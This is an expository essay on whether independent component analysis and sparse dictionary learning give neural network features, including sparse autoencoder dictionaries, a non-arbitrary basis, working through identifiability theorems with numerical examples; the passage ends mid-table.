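# Do non-Gaussian and sparse data give neural network features a non-arbitrary basis?

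## The rotation problem and what it means to identify a basis

Many statistical methods explain measured variables as mixtures of hidden ones. Psychologists explain scores on dozens of tests by a handful of abilities, and engineers explain the signals at several microphones by several voices. Researchers now use such methods to analyze the internal states of neural networks, where the hidden variables are called features. All these methods face the rotation problem. If a method uses only the correlations among the measured variables, one can rotate the hidden variables into a different set, with a different meaning, that fits the data equally well. Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse dictionary learning remove this freedom with further assumptions. ICA assumes that the hidden variables are independent and do not follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), while dictionary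 learning assumes that most of them are zero at any moment. Researchers disagree about whether the directions these methods find in a neural network are parts of the network or products of the assumptions.

The standard illustration, which Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, use to open their tutorial, is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. Call the voices s₁ and s₂, suppose that they are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, and let the recordings be

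x₁ = 3s₁ + s₂
x₂ = 2s₁ + 4s₂

Each instant gives a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane. The first voice pushes the point along the direction (3, 2) and the second along (1, 4), so these two directions are one pair of axes for the data. Now define t₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ and t₂ = −0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂, which is the old pair turned through 53 degrees. The new variables are also uncorrelated with variance one, and in terms of them the same recordings are

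x₁ = 2.6t₁ − 1.8t₂
x₂ = 4.4t₁ + 0.8t₂

Both descriptions reproduce every recorded point exactly, and both imply variances of 10 and 20 and a covariance of 10. But t₁ and t₂ each blend the two speakers, so neither is a single voice. Someone who has only the variances and the covariance can't tell this, and every other rotation angle gives another pair of axes that works equally well.

In general, x = As, where s is the list of unobserved sources, x is the list of observed variables, and A is the mixing matrix. Each column of A is the direction in which one source moves the data. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance one, the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ. Replacing A with AQ, where Q is any rotation, leaves the covariance unchanged, because QQᵀ = I and so AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. The covariance therefore can't distinguish A from AQ. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation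 models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains this by counting. With n variables, the mixing matrix has n² unknown entries, but the covariance matrix is symmetric and has only n(n + 1)/2 distinct ones. The difference is n(n − 1)/2, which is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in n dimensions, or one angle in the case of two microphones.

Whitening multiplies x by a matrix V chosen so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. The new mixing matrix VA then satisfies VA(VA)ᵀ = I, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. An exercise in *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as solving half of the ICA problem. The other half is to find VA, which the covariance cannot determine because rotating white data leaves their covariance unchanged.

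If the sources are Gaussian, no other statistic identifies the rotation either. The joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that the Gaussian case is a real exception and not a weakness of the proofs. For independent sources that are not Gaussian, a theorem going back to the 1950s shows that the rest of the distribution determines the rotation.

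### Repeatable answers and right answers

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of some parameter θ. It is identifiable if different values of θ always give different distributions over the observations. This property does not depend on sample size or algorithm, so where it fails, even infinite data and unlimited computation do not help. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a program that simulates a coin flip by drawing a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads is identifiable, but it depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so μ and σ are not identifiable separately. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2.

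In practice, people settle for identifiability up to certain permitted changes. Some are unavoidable in the mixing model because, whatever the sources are, one can renumber them along with the columns of A, double a column and halve its source, or flip the signs of both without changing the data.

For neural networks the classical definition leaves something out, because it takes for granted that the data came from some member of the family. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, therefore split the notion in two. Consider every setting of a model's parameters that minimises its expected loss, and let r and r′ be the representations that two such settings produce. The model is *statistically identifiable* if r and r′ always agree up to a simple change g from a stated group (rotations, say, or renumberings with sign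 flips) and a tolerance ε:

‖r − g(r′)‖ ≤ ε

It is *structurally identifiable* if every optimal r also matches a particular unobserved quantity u that took part in generating the data:

‖g(r) − u‖ ≤ ε

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, at least when the permitted changes cannot stretch distances without limit. The converse is false. For example, fitting a straight line by least squares to children's heights from birth to eighteen has a single optimum, so everyone who uses the same data gets the same growth rate in centimetres per year. But a constant rate is wrong, because infants grow quickly, ten-year-olds grow slowly, and eighteen-year-olds have mostly stopped growing.

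Nelson and colleagues discuss the general form of this case, using the example of a linear regression fitted to a curved relationship. The fitted line does match something real, the straight line nearest to the true curve, so whether a repeatable answer is right depends on what one wanted to estimate. They also observe that in linear ICA a repeatable answer has rarely differed from the right one, because the theorems assume that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources. If that assumption is false, there may be no decomposition into independent parts for the theorems to identify.

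### A space with almost no axes

A neural network turns an input into an output through long lists of numbers called activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the central list is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. The network starts with a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer adds something to it. A layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it by adding its result through another. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token.

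Layers read from and write to the stream only through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. If a layer computes Wx, rotating the activation to Qx and replacing W by WQᵀ leaves its output unchanged, because WQᵀQx = Wx. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) demonstrates this in a few lines of code. Making the corresponding change to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it gives a network with the same behaviour but different weights and stream activations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no "privileged basis". A proposition in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states that, for an idealised class of networks, the change need not be a rotation and can mix the coordinates so thoroughly that no coordinate of the old network lines up with any coordinate of the new one.

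There are small exceptions. Before a layer reads the stream, the network normalises the vector. The common method called RMSNorm divides it by its root-mean-square size, which, as *ARO* (2026) points out, commutes with rotation and leaves the symmetry exact. Many models then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and in that case, according to Han, the symmetry holds only approximately for a general rotation, with an error that grows with the spread of the gains. (One can often fold the gains into the next matrix, so this exception is partly a matter of bookkeeping.)

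Training can also produce preferred axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, so a rotation of the stream has 818,560 free angles. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if all directions are alike. Yet when they switched to a normalisation unaffected by rotation and rotated the trained model at random, its loss hardly changed. They also trained models with a fixed random rotation inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned just as well, and the heavy tails disappeared from the stream's coordinates. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates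 in which the weights are stored. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds another possible source of preferred axes, an output matrix that is frozen and so cannot rotate with the stream. Because a model can perform equally well without the outlying coordinates, they are poor candidates for the units in which it represents anything.

For neurons, by contrast, the architecture does supply axes. Inside a layer, the network applies a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, to each coordinate separately, and this does not commute with rotation. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). But an axis does not necessarily have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that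 responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Han concludes from the stream's rotational symmetry that the coordinates of an activation have no meaning. That seems right about the coordinates, but the symmetry rotates weights and activations together, so the cloud of activations that the network produces over many inputs keeps its shape. If the cloud has long arms in certain directions, the arms rotate with it, and one could find them without knowing which coordinates the programmers used.

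### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The usual proposal for what the arms might be is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space and the concept's strength as the distance along it. The network represents several concepts at once as the sum of their vectors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are represented this way, from a strong form, in which all are. It cites counterexamples to the strong form in some models, and treats the success of linear probes and of steering a model by adding vectors to its activations as evidence for the weak form. If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a mixture x = As, where the sources s are the strengths of the features and the columns of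 A are their directions.

Unlike in the microphone example, a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. With sparser features, each usually zero, the network began to store more than five, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Features that share dimensions interfere, but the interference adds little error if they are rarely active together.

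With more sources than observed variables, whitening no longer reduces the problem to a rotation. Even if A is known, the sources are not determined, because infinitely many values of s produce the same x. Sparsity is then needed to choose among them, by selecting the s with few non-zero entries. A set of directions used to build activations from sparse coefficients is called a dictionary. Each direction is an atom, and the coefficients that build one activation are its sparse code.

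The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns all of these from activations alone. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, an encoder computes the code

f(x) = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it as

x̂ = b + Df(x)

where the columns of D are the atoms, each of length one, E is the encoder's matrix, and b and c are constant offsets. Training minimises the average of

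‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. The same method works on the residual stream. However, the reconstructions are far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues report that when reconstructions from a dictionary with 16 million atoms replaced the original activations in GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

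The sparsity penalty breaks the rotational symmetry. For any rotation Q, replacing the dictionary D with DQᵀ and the code f with Qf leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the error term is the same. But the penalty rises from 1 for the code (1, 0) to 1.41 for the same code rotated by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the activations doesn't change the best achievable loss, because the dictionary can rotate with them, so an SAE gives the coordinate axes no special role. Its dictionary does depend on the penalty, and it will return one whatever data it is trained on. If it were trained on isotropic Gaussian data, every rotation of the dictionary it returned would do equally well.

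If the architecture supplies no axes, we can ask whether the statistics of the activations supply them, and whether those axes would belong to the network. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They stayed agnostic, but took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features exist beyond any single model. Whether the statistics supply axes is a question of statistical identifiability, and one can test it by training the same autoencoder twice, though the two runs do not always agree. Whether the axes belong to the network is a question of structural identifiability, which requires a true set of variables, u, to compare them with. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) take u to be the hidden causes of the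 data, such as the presence of an elephant in a picture, and concede that positing them is controversial, akin to positing a Platonic reality. Another candidate for u is whatever variables the network itself computes with. These may differ from the hidden causes, since a dictionary could faithfully recover the topics of the training text even if no later layer ever used them one at a time.

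## Why independent non-Gaussian sources fix the axes

The central theorem of ICA, which Pierre Comon published in 1994, applies to data x = As, where the mixing matrix A is square and invertible, the sources s are independent with mean zero and variance one, and at most one of them is Gaussian. If the same data can also be written as x = A′s′, where A′ is invertible and the entries of s′ are independent with mean zero and variance one, then A′ has the same columns as A, except that their order and signs may differ, and s′ contains the same sources with the same changes. If we drop the convention that sources have variance one, the lengths of the columns may differ too.

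Forré proves a version with fewer assumptions. Only one of the two descriptions has to meet the condition on Gaussian sources, so another model with more Gaussian sources cannot reproduce the data. The sources need not have finite variance or any other finite moment.

In the microphone example, the blends t₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ and t₂ = −0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂ were uncorrelated, like the voices themselves, but by the theorem they are dependent unless both voices are Gaussian. Each blend contains both voices, so when either speaker is loud, t₁ and t₂ both tend to be large in magnitude. Suppose each voice follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The average of t₁²t₂² is then 2.38, whereas for independent variables with variance one it would be 1.

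### From Darmois–Skitovich to the theorem

Comon's theorem rests on a result that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the 1950s. Take independent variables s₁, …, sₙ and form two weighted sums of them:

u = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ
v = b₁s₁ + … + bₙsₙ

If u and v are independent, then every sⱼ that appears in both sums with a non-zero weight is Gaussian. So two mixtures that share a non-Gaussian source cannot be independent.

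The full proof needs complex analysis, but Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short argument for sources with smooth densities, and for two sources it takes only a few lines. After whitening, the mixtures are a rotation of the sources:

u = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ
v = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Write g₁ and g₂ for the logarithms of the two source densities. The log density of (u, v) is g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂), and differentiating it once in u and once in v gives

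sin θ cos θ [g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁)]

If u and v are independent, their log density is a function of u plus a function of v, so this mixed derivative is zero everywhere. Then either sin θ cos θ = 0 or g₁″(s₁) = g₂″(s₂) for every pair of values. In the first case, the rotation is by a multiple of 90 degrees, which can only swap the sources or flip their signs. In the second, both second derivatives must be constant, because s₁ and s₂ can vary separately. The log densities are then quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian.

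Since As = A′s′, the rival sources are s′ = Cs, where C = A′⁻¹A. The entry of C in row i and column j is the weight of sⱼ in the rival source s′ᵢ. To prove Comon's theorem, we need to show that C has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column.

If a source sⱼ is non-Gaussian, column j of C has exactly one non-zero entry. If it had two or more, sⱼ would appear in two rival sources, which are independent by assumption, so sⱼ would be Gaussian by Darmois–Skitovich. If it had none, C would not be invertible. When no source is Gaussian, this holds for every column. No two of the non-zero entries can share a row, because their columns would then be proportional and C would not be invertible. So C can only reorder the sources and flip their signs, since all variances are one.

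Now suppose one source, sₙ, is Gaussian. The other n − 1 columns each have one non-zero entry, all in different rows. In the remaining row, only the entry for sₙ can be non-zero, so one rival source is a multiple of sₙ. If sₙ also appeared in another rival source, the two would be correlated, but rival sources are assumed to be independent. So column n also has only one non-zero entry. This last step fails with two Gaussian sources, because two mixtures of the same two Gaussians can be independent.

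The argument uses only the pairwise independence of the rival sources. Younes (2025) points out in *Introduction to Machine Learning* that anyone looking for the axes therefore need only find components that are pairwise independent, a much weaker condition than mutual independence.

### Kurtosis along every direction

The theorem guarantees that the axes are unique but doesn't tell us how to find them. For most sources, excess kurtosis will do. Whiten data from two sources and read them along the direction at angle θ from the first source, which gives y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. Since y has variance one at every angle, its excess kurtosis is E[y⁴] − 3. When we expand the fourth power, every term with an odd power of a source averages to zero, which leaves

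E[y⁴] = E[s₁⁴] cos⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + E[s₂⁴] sin⁴θ

We can also write 3 as 3(cos²θ + sin²θ)², or 3 cos⁴θ + 6 cos²θ sin²θ + 3 sin⁴θ. Subtracting cancels the middle term, and with κ₁ and κ₂ for the excess kurtoses of the sources the result is

κ(θ) = κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ

The Laplace distribution has κ = 3 and the uniform distribution, which is flat, has κ = −1.2. The formula then gives these values:

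| Sources | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Laplace | 3 | 1.88 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 3 |
| Uniform, uniform | −1.2 | −0.75 | −0.6 | −0.75 | −1.2 |
| Laplace, uniform | 3 | 1.61 | 0.45 | −0.49 | −1.2 |
| Laplace, Gaussian | 3 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Gaussian, Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two sources have the same kurtosis, the curve is most extreme on the true axes and half as large midway between them. For example, if the voices are Laplace, the blend t₁, at 53 degrees, has a kurtosis of 1.62. With a Laplace and a uniform source, the curve crosses zero near 51 degrees, so the mixture at that angle looks Gaussian by this measure even though neither source is. With one Gaussian source, only one axis has a peak, but that is enough to find both because the axes are perpendicular after whitening. With two Gaussian sources, the curve is flat and doesn't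 reveal the axes.

For n sources and a direction with weights w₁, …, wₙ whose squares sum to 1, the formula becomes Σ wⱼ⁴κⱼ. Forré shows that the absolute value of this sum is largest only along the source with the largest |κⱼ|, or along any of the sources that tie for largest. One can find that source, then repeat the search among the directions perpendicular to it.

Sparse sources are especially easy to pick out. Suppose a variable takes the values a and −a with probability p each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p), so a variable that is active one per cent of the time has an excess kurtosis of 97. Yet it has no tails in the usual sense, because it never exceeds a in magnitude. Forré therefore warns against equating high kurtosis with slowly decaying tails, because a variable can have high kurtosis simply because its rare values lie many standard deviations from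 its mean.

The same formula shows that kurtosis can fail to reveal the axes even when the theorem holds. At p = 1/6 the kurtosis is zero, although a variable with three possible values is not Gaussian. Two such sources give a flat kurtosis curve, but their data form a square grid of nine points, and a plot would show the grid's orientation. The average of y⁶ also reveals it, since it is 9 along the axes and 13.5 at 45 degrees. So a flat curve for one contrast function does not prove that the data have no axes.

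Sample size also matters. With N independent samples of nearly Gaussian data, a measured kurtosis has a standard error of about √(24/N). If both sources have κ = 0.1, the curve falls by only 0.05 between the axes and the midpoint. That drop is about one standard error with 10,000 samples and ten with a million. The theorem assumes that we know the distribution exactly, so it covers even these weakly non-Gaussian sources, but in a small sample they behave much like Gaussian ones.

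### Non-Gaussian data without axes

Non-Gaussian data don't always have identifiable axes, though people often shorten the theorem to that claim. Some non-Gaussian distributions look the same after every rotation, as a standard Gaussian does. A distribution with this property is called spherical, and if it has a density, the density depends only on the distance from the origin. Examples include the uniform distribution over a disc centred on the origin and the multivariate Student t, which we get by drawing a standard Gaussian vector and dividing all its coordinates by the same random number (the square root of the ratio of an independent chi-squared variable to its degrees of freedom).

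The Student t can be very far from Gaussian. With ν degrees of freedom, its excess kurtosis is 6/(ν − 4) for ν > 4, which gives 1 for ν = 10 and 6 for ν = 5. But its kurtosis is the same in every direction, and so is every other statistic. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because they share a divisor, and they all tend to be large when that divisor is small. If we scale the case ν = 10 to variance one, the average of x₁²x₂² is 1.33, whereas independence would make it 1.

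The Herschel–Maxwell theorem explains why none of this contradicts Comon. John Herschel used the argument in 1850 for errors of measurement and James Clerk Maxwell in 1860 for the velocities of gas molecules. Suppose that x and y are independent, with continuous positive densities p and q, and that their joint distribution is spherical. Then for some function h,

log p(x) + log q(y) = h(x² + y²)

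Setting y = 0 and then x = 0 gives log p(x) and log q(y) in terms of h, and putting these back into the equation gives

h(x²) + h(y²) = h(x² + y²) + h(0)

The only continuous functions that satisfy this are straight lines. The joint density is therefore proportional to exp(−c(x² + y²)), which is a Gaussian, so no other distribution is both spherical and independent along its axes.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem gives a similar result under a weaker assumption. The coordinates only have to be independent before and after one rotation, by any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees. The distribution doesn't have to stay unchanged under all rotations.

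Independence therefore matters as much as non-Gaussianity. Without independent sources, even data that are not spherical may have no unique pair of axes. For example, points spread evenly over a regular hexagon look different after a rotation by 30 degrees but the same after one by 60, so whatever pair of perpendicular axes a method chooses, the pair turned by 60 degrees fits just as well. Less symmetrical data will usually have a direction of greatest kurtosis, and everyone who maximises kurtosis will find it. But if the data are not a mixture of independent sources, Comon's theorem gives no reason to think this direction played any part in generating them.

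An argument for special axes in a neural network needs evidence that the shape of the activation distribution differs between directions, not just that the activations are non-Gaussian. If the activations were Gaussian vectors whose overall length varied greatly from token to token, every direction would have high kurtosis, but none would be special.

### Gaussian sources, noise and superposition

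When several sources are Gaussian, the theorem fails only for those sources. The data still determine the column for each non-Gaussian source and the subspace shared by the Gaussian ones, but any rotation within that subspace fits the data equally well. With 100 sources, whitening leaves a rotation with 4,950 free angles. If ten of the sources are Gaussian, non-Gaussianity fixes all but 45 of those angles.

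Measured data also contain noise, so suppose that x = As + e, where e is Gaussian, independent of the sources and with any covariance. Forré proves that the data still fix the number of sources and the columns of A, up to order, sign and length, as long as every source is non-Gaussian and no column is zero or a multiple of another. The quantity E[y⁴] − 3E[y²]², the excess kurtosis before division by the squared variance, shows why this is plausible for sources with mean zero. It is additive over independent variables and zero for a Gaussian, so the noise contributes nothing to it. However, the covariance of x is now AAᵀ plus the covariance of the noise, so the usual step of whitening x no longer turns A into a rotation.

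Noise also makes it unclear what counts as a source. Let x be a fair coin worth +1 or −1, plus an independent Gaussian. We can call the coin the source and the Gaussian the noise, or call the whole sum a source and say there is no noise. Both models satisfy the assumptions. Forré removes the ambiguity by requiring sources to be "Gaussian-free", meaning that we cannot split off an independent Gaussian part from them. The Laplace distribution qualifies, and so does any variable that never goes below zero, such as the coefficients of a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU. If the columns of A are also linearly independent (so there are no more sources than dimensions), the data fix the covariance of the noise and, up to shift and scale, the distribution of every source. We still cannot recover the value of each source at each moment, because we cannot subtract noise we have not observed.

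Forré's result on the columns also covers superposition. Take three sources in a plane, with

x₁ = s₁ + s₃
x₂ = s₂ + s₃

If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, the distribution of x fixes the number of directions and the directions themselves, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Kurtosis alone is not enough to find them, because the fourth-order statistics along all directions of a plane reduce to five numbers, while three sources have six unknowns, a direction and a strength for each. Finding them therefore also requires higher moments.

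Recovering the source values still requires a further assumption such as sparsity, since the point (1, 1) could come from s = (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A weighted sum of the coordinates of x can't isolate a single source, because in d dimensions it can cancel at most d − 1 sources if the columns are in general position. If 512 neurons carried 4,096 features, every such sum would contain at least 3,585 of them.

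Networks can also violate the condition that no column is a multiple of another. In the toy network described earlier, the two columns in each opposite pair are multiples of each other, so in ICA the pair counts as a single source, equal to one feature minus the other. An autoencoder with non-negative coefficients can represent the pair as two atoms, but this split comes from the sign constraint and is not supported by Comon's theorem.

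### Other ways to break the symmetry

Variance can also fix the axes if the columns of A are perpendicular and have different lengths. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are then the directions of the columns, so principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, recovers them up to sign. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) illustrates this with four shapes. Variance alone is enough to straighten a tilted rectangle or ellipse, because each is longer in one direction than the other. A square has the same variance in every direction, but making its coordinates independent still straightens it. Neither method works for a circle.

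The assumption of perpendicular columns matters because PCA can return the wrong axes without it. In the microphone data, the two voices lie along directions at 34 and 76 degrees, only 42 degrees apart. PCA returns one axis at 58 degrees, between the two speakers' directions, and another at right angles to it. Everyone who runs PCA on these data will get the same axes, but neither matches a speaker's direction. In superposition, the columns cannot all be perpendicular, because there are more features than dimensions, and a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions.

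Changes over time can also identify the sources, even Gaussian ones. Suppose the first speaker talks twice as loudly in the second half of the recording, so that the variance of s₁ rises from 1 to 4. The variances of the recordings rise from 10 and 20 to 37 and 32, and their covariance rises from 10 to 28. The increases are 27, 12 and 18, which are three times 3², 2² and 3 × 2, so we can read the column (3, 2) directly from them. Comparing two periods fixes all the columns if every source's variance changes by a different factor. Hyvärinen and colleagues list both this method and a related one that uses autocorrelation, the degree to which a signal resembles itself a moment earlier. The covariance between x now and x a moment ago is A times a diagonal matrix times Aᵀ, so it can also fix the columns if the sources have different autocorrelations.

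One can also make assumptions about A itself. In *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assume that each source reaches only some of the observed variables, so A contains many zeros. Rotating A leaves AAᵀ unchanged but usually fills in the zeros. They therefore look for the matrix with the fewest non-zero entries among those that reproduce the covariance, and prove that it is A, up to the order and signs of its columns, under three conditions. The first is that reordering rows and columns can make A triangular, and the search considers only matrices of this kind. The second excludes numerical coincidences in the covariance, which have probability zero if the non-zero entries of A are drawn from a continuous distribution. The third is that, for any two sources, the sets of variables they reach differ in more than one member.

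Ng and colleagues show that this last condition is necessary for any method that relies only on covariance and sparsity. For example, suppose that one voice reaches two microphones, with weights 3 and 2, and another reaches only the second, with weight 4. The variances are 9 and 20, and the covariance is 6. But the variances and covariance are the same if one voice reaches only the first microphone, with weight 2.68, and another reaches both, with weights 1.34 and 4.47. The mixing matrix also has a single zero in both cases. The condition does hold with three microphones when one voice reaches all of them and two more reach one each. The shared voice then has a detectable effect on the covariance matrix Σ. If the first microphone picks up only that voice, Σ₁₁Σ₂₃ = Σ₁₂Σ₁₃, and the corresponding equations for the other two microphones are in general false.

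In a sparse mixing matrix, each source affects few of the measured variables, however often it is active. This differs from a sparse code, in which few sources are active at a time. The residual stream's coordinates are nearly arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect a feature to affect only a few of them. Even if it did, rotating the stream would remove the zeros from the mixing matrix. The rotation would not change the sources' independence or non-Gaussianity, because these are properties of the sources.

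## Why sparse codes fix a dictionary larger than the space

Sparse dictionary learning doesn't need independent sources, because it can find the atoms from where the data lie. Suppose a plane has three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one is active at a time, with a coefficient that varies from point to point. The data then lie on three lines through the origin, and the directions of the lines give the atoms, up to sign and length. The three coefficients are not independent, since whenever one is non-zero the other two are zero. The distribution of points along each line doesn't matter, and could even be Gaussian.

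Now suppose that two atoms may be active at a time. Any two non-parallel directions span the plane, so they can rebuild every data point with two coefficients. Under this limit, the three original atoms are therefore no better than any others that span the plane.

### The spark condition

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. A dictionary A satisfies the *spark condition* for k if two different k-sparse codes never produce the same data point:

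Aa = Aa′ implies a = a′, for all k-sparse a and a′

If Aa = Aa′, then A(a − a′) = 0, and the difference a − a′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. Conversely, any vector with at most 2k non-zero entries can be written as the difference of two k-sparse codes. The condition therefore holds exactly when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. An n-dimensional space contains at most n linearly independent vectors, so a dictionary with at least 2k atoms can meet the condition only if n ≥ 2k. For example, codes in a plane can have at most one active atom, and codes with two active atoms need at least four dimensions.

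The number of atoms, m, hardly matters here. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary satisfies the condition once n ≥ 2k. If the entries are drawn from a continuous distribution, exceptions have probability zero. In a 768-dimensional activation space, a dictionary could have a million atoms and still satisfy the condition with 384 active at once. Checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies it is NP-hard, and trained networks may produce exceptions. For example, two atoms that point in opposite directions, like those in the toy model of superposition, are linearly dependent and so violate the condition even for k = 1.

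### The Hillar–Sommer theorem

The spark condition guarantees unique codes when we already know the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the same condition is enough to make the dictionary unique too, given suitable data. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. For any k < m, they construct a set of

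N = k · C(m, k)²

k-sparse codes that works for every dictionary A satisfying the spark condition. If another dictionary B with m atoms reproduces all N data points exactly, using k-sparse codes of its own, then B and its codes are the same as A and the original codes, up to order, sign and length. B doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the theorem to sparse autoencoders in a slightly weaker form that assumes the condition for both dictionaries.

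The proof first shows that every subspace spanned by k atoms of A is also spanned by k atoms of B. For each set of k atoms of A, the data include k · C(m, k) points built from those atoms, with any k of the points linearly independent. B has only C(m, k) sets of k atoms, so at least k of these points use the same set in B. Those k points span the subspace spanned by the k atoms of A. They also lie in the subspace spanned by the k atoms of B, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are equal.

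Intersections then separate the atoms. For k = 2, the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 3 in the line along atom 1. For larger k, the proof removes one dimension at a time in the same way. The data within a single plane may not determine the atoms' directions, for instance if the coefficients of atoms 1 and 2 are independent Gaussians, but the plane's intersections with other planes do.

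### How much data, and how much variety

For 16 atoms with 3 active at a time, C(16, 3) = 560, so the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 data points. Song and colleagues tried these sizes in 8 dimensions with only 50,000 points. Their TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, learned atoms that matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of about 0.97. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty reached 0.63.

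The theorem's count is sufficient, but Hillar and Sommer also prove that fewer points can be enough. Once we fix a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, k + 1 random codes for each set of k atoms are enough with probability one. In this example, that is 4 × 560 = 2,240 points, or four for each set of three atoms. The 50,000 points gave each set about 89 on average.

Neither count can be met at the size of a real SAE. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time, on 512 million tokens. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096, so the first count is about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ and the second about 10⁹⁸. Both also require every set of 40 atoms to occur, and most such combinations of concepts would never occur in any text.

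These numbers are so large partly because the proofs must exclude every rival dictionary, however it assigns atoms to data points. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) prove in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that on the order of n log n samples are enough to determine the codes when the dictionary is square and the codes are random. The larger counts are therefore a poor guide to how much data an SAE needs in practice, but they do prevent us from using the Hillar–Sommer theorem to certify one.

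A lack of variety is a more serious obstacle, because more data of the same kind won't cure it. If atoms 1 and 2 are always active together, their plane never appears as anything but a whole, and any two directions in it may serve equally well. The rotation problem is then back, in two dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar give a condition that prevents this: for each atom, the sets of active atoms that contain it must have no other atom in common. Surprisingly few sets can meet it. Arrange 16 atoms in a four-by-four grid and let each data point use either one row or one column. These eight sets are enough, out of 1,820 possible sets of four, because a row and a column share exactly one atom. (The proof still asks for thousands of points in each set.)

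We also need to limit the size of the dictionary. Otherwise, a rival dictionary could make every data point an atom, and each code would have a single non-zero entry. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we may guess too high. In the grid example, Garfinkle and Hillar guarantee that a dictionary of 18 atoms that fits enough data contains at least 14 of the 16 true ones. No dictionary with fewer than 16 atoms fits that data.

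Sparse dictionary learning and ICA leave the same freedoms of order, sign and length, but they get there from different assumptions:

| | ICA | Sparse dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence between sources | None | Allowed, if the sets of active atoms vary enough |
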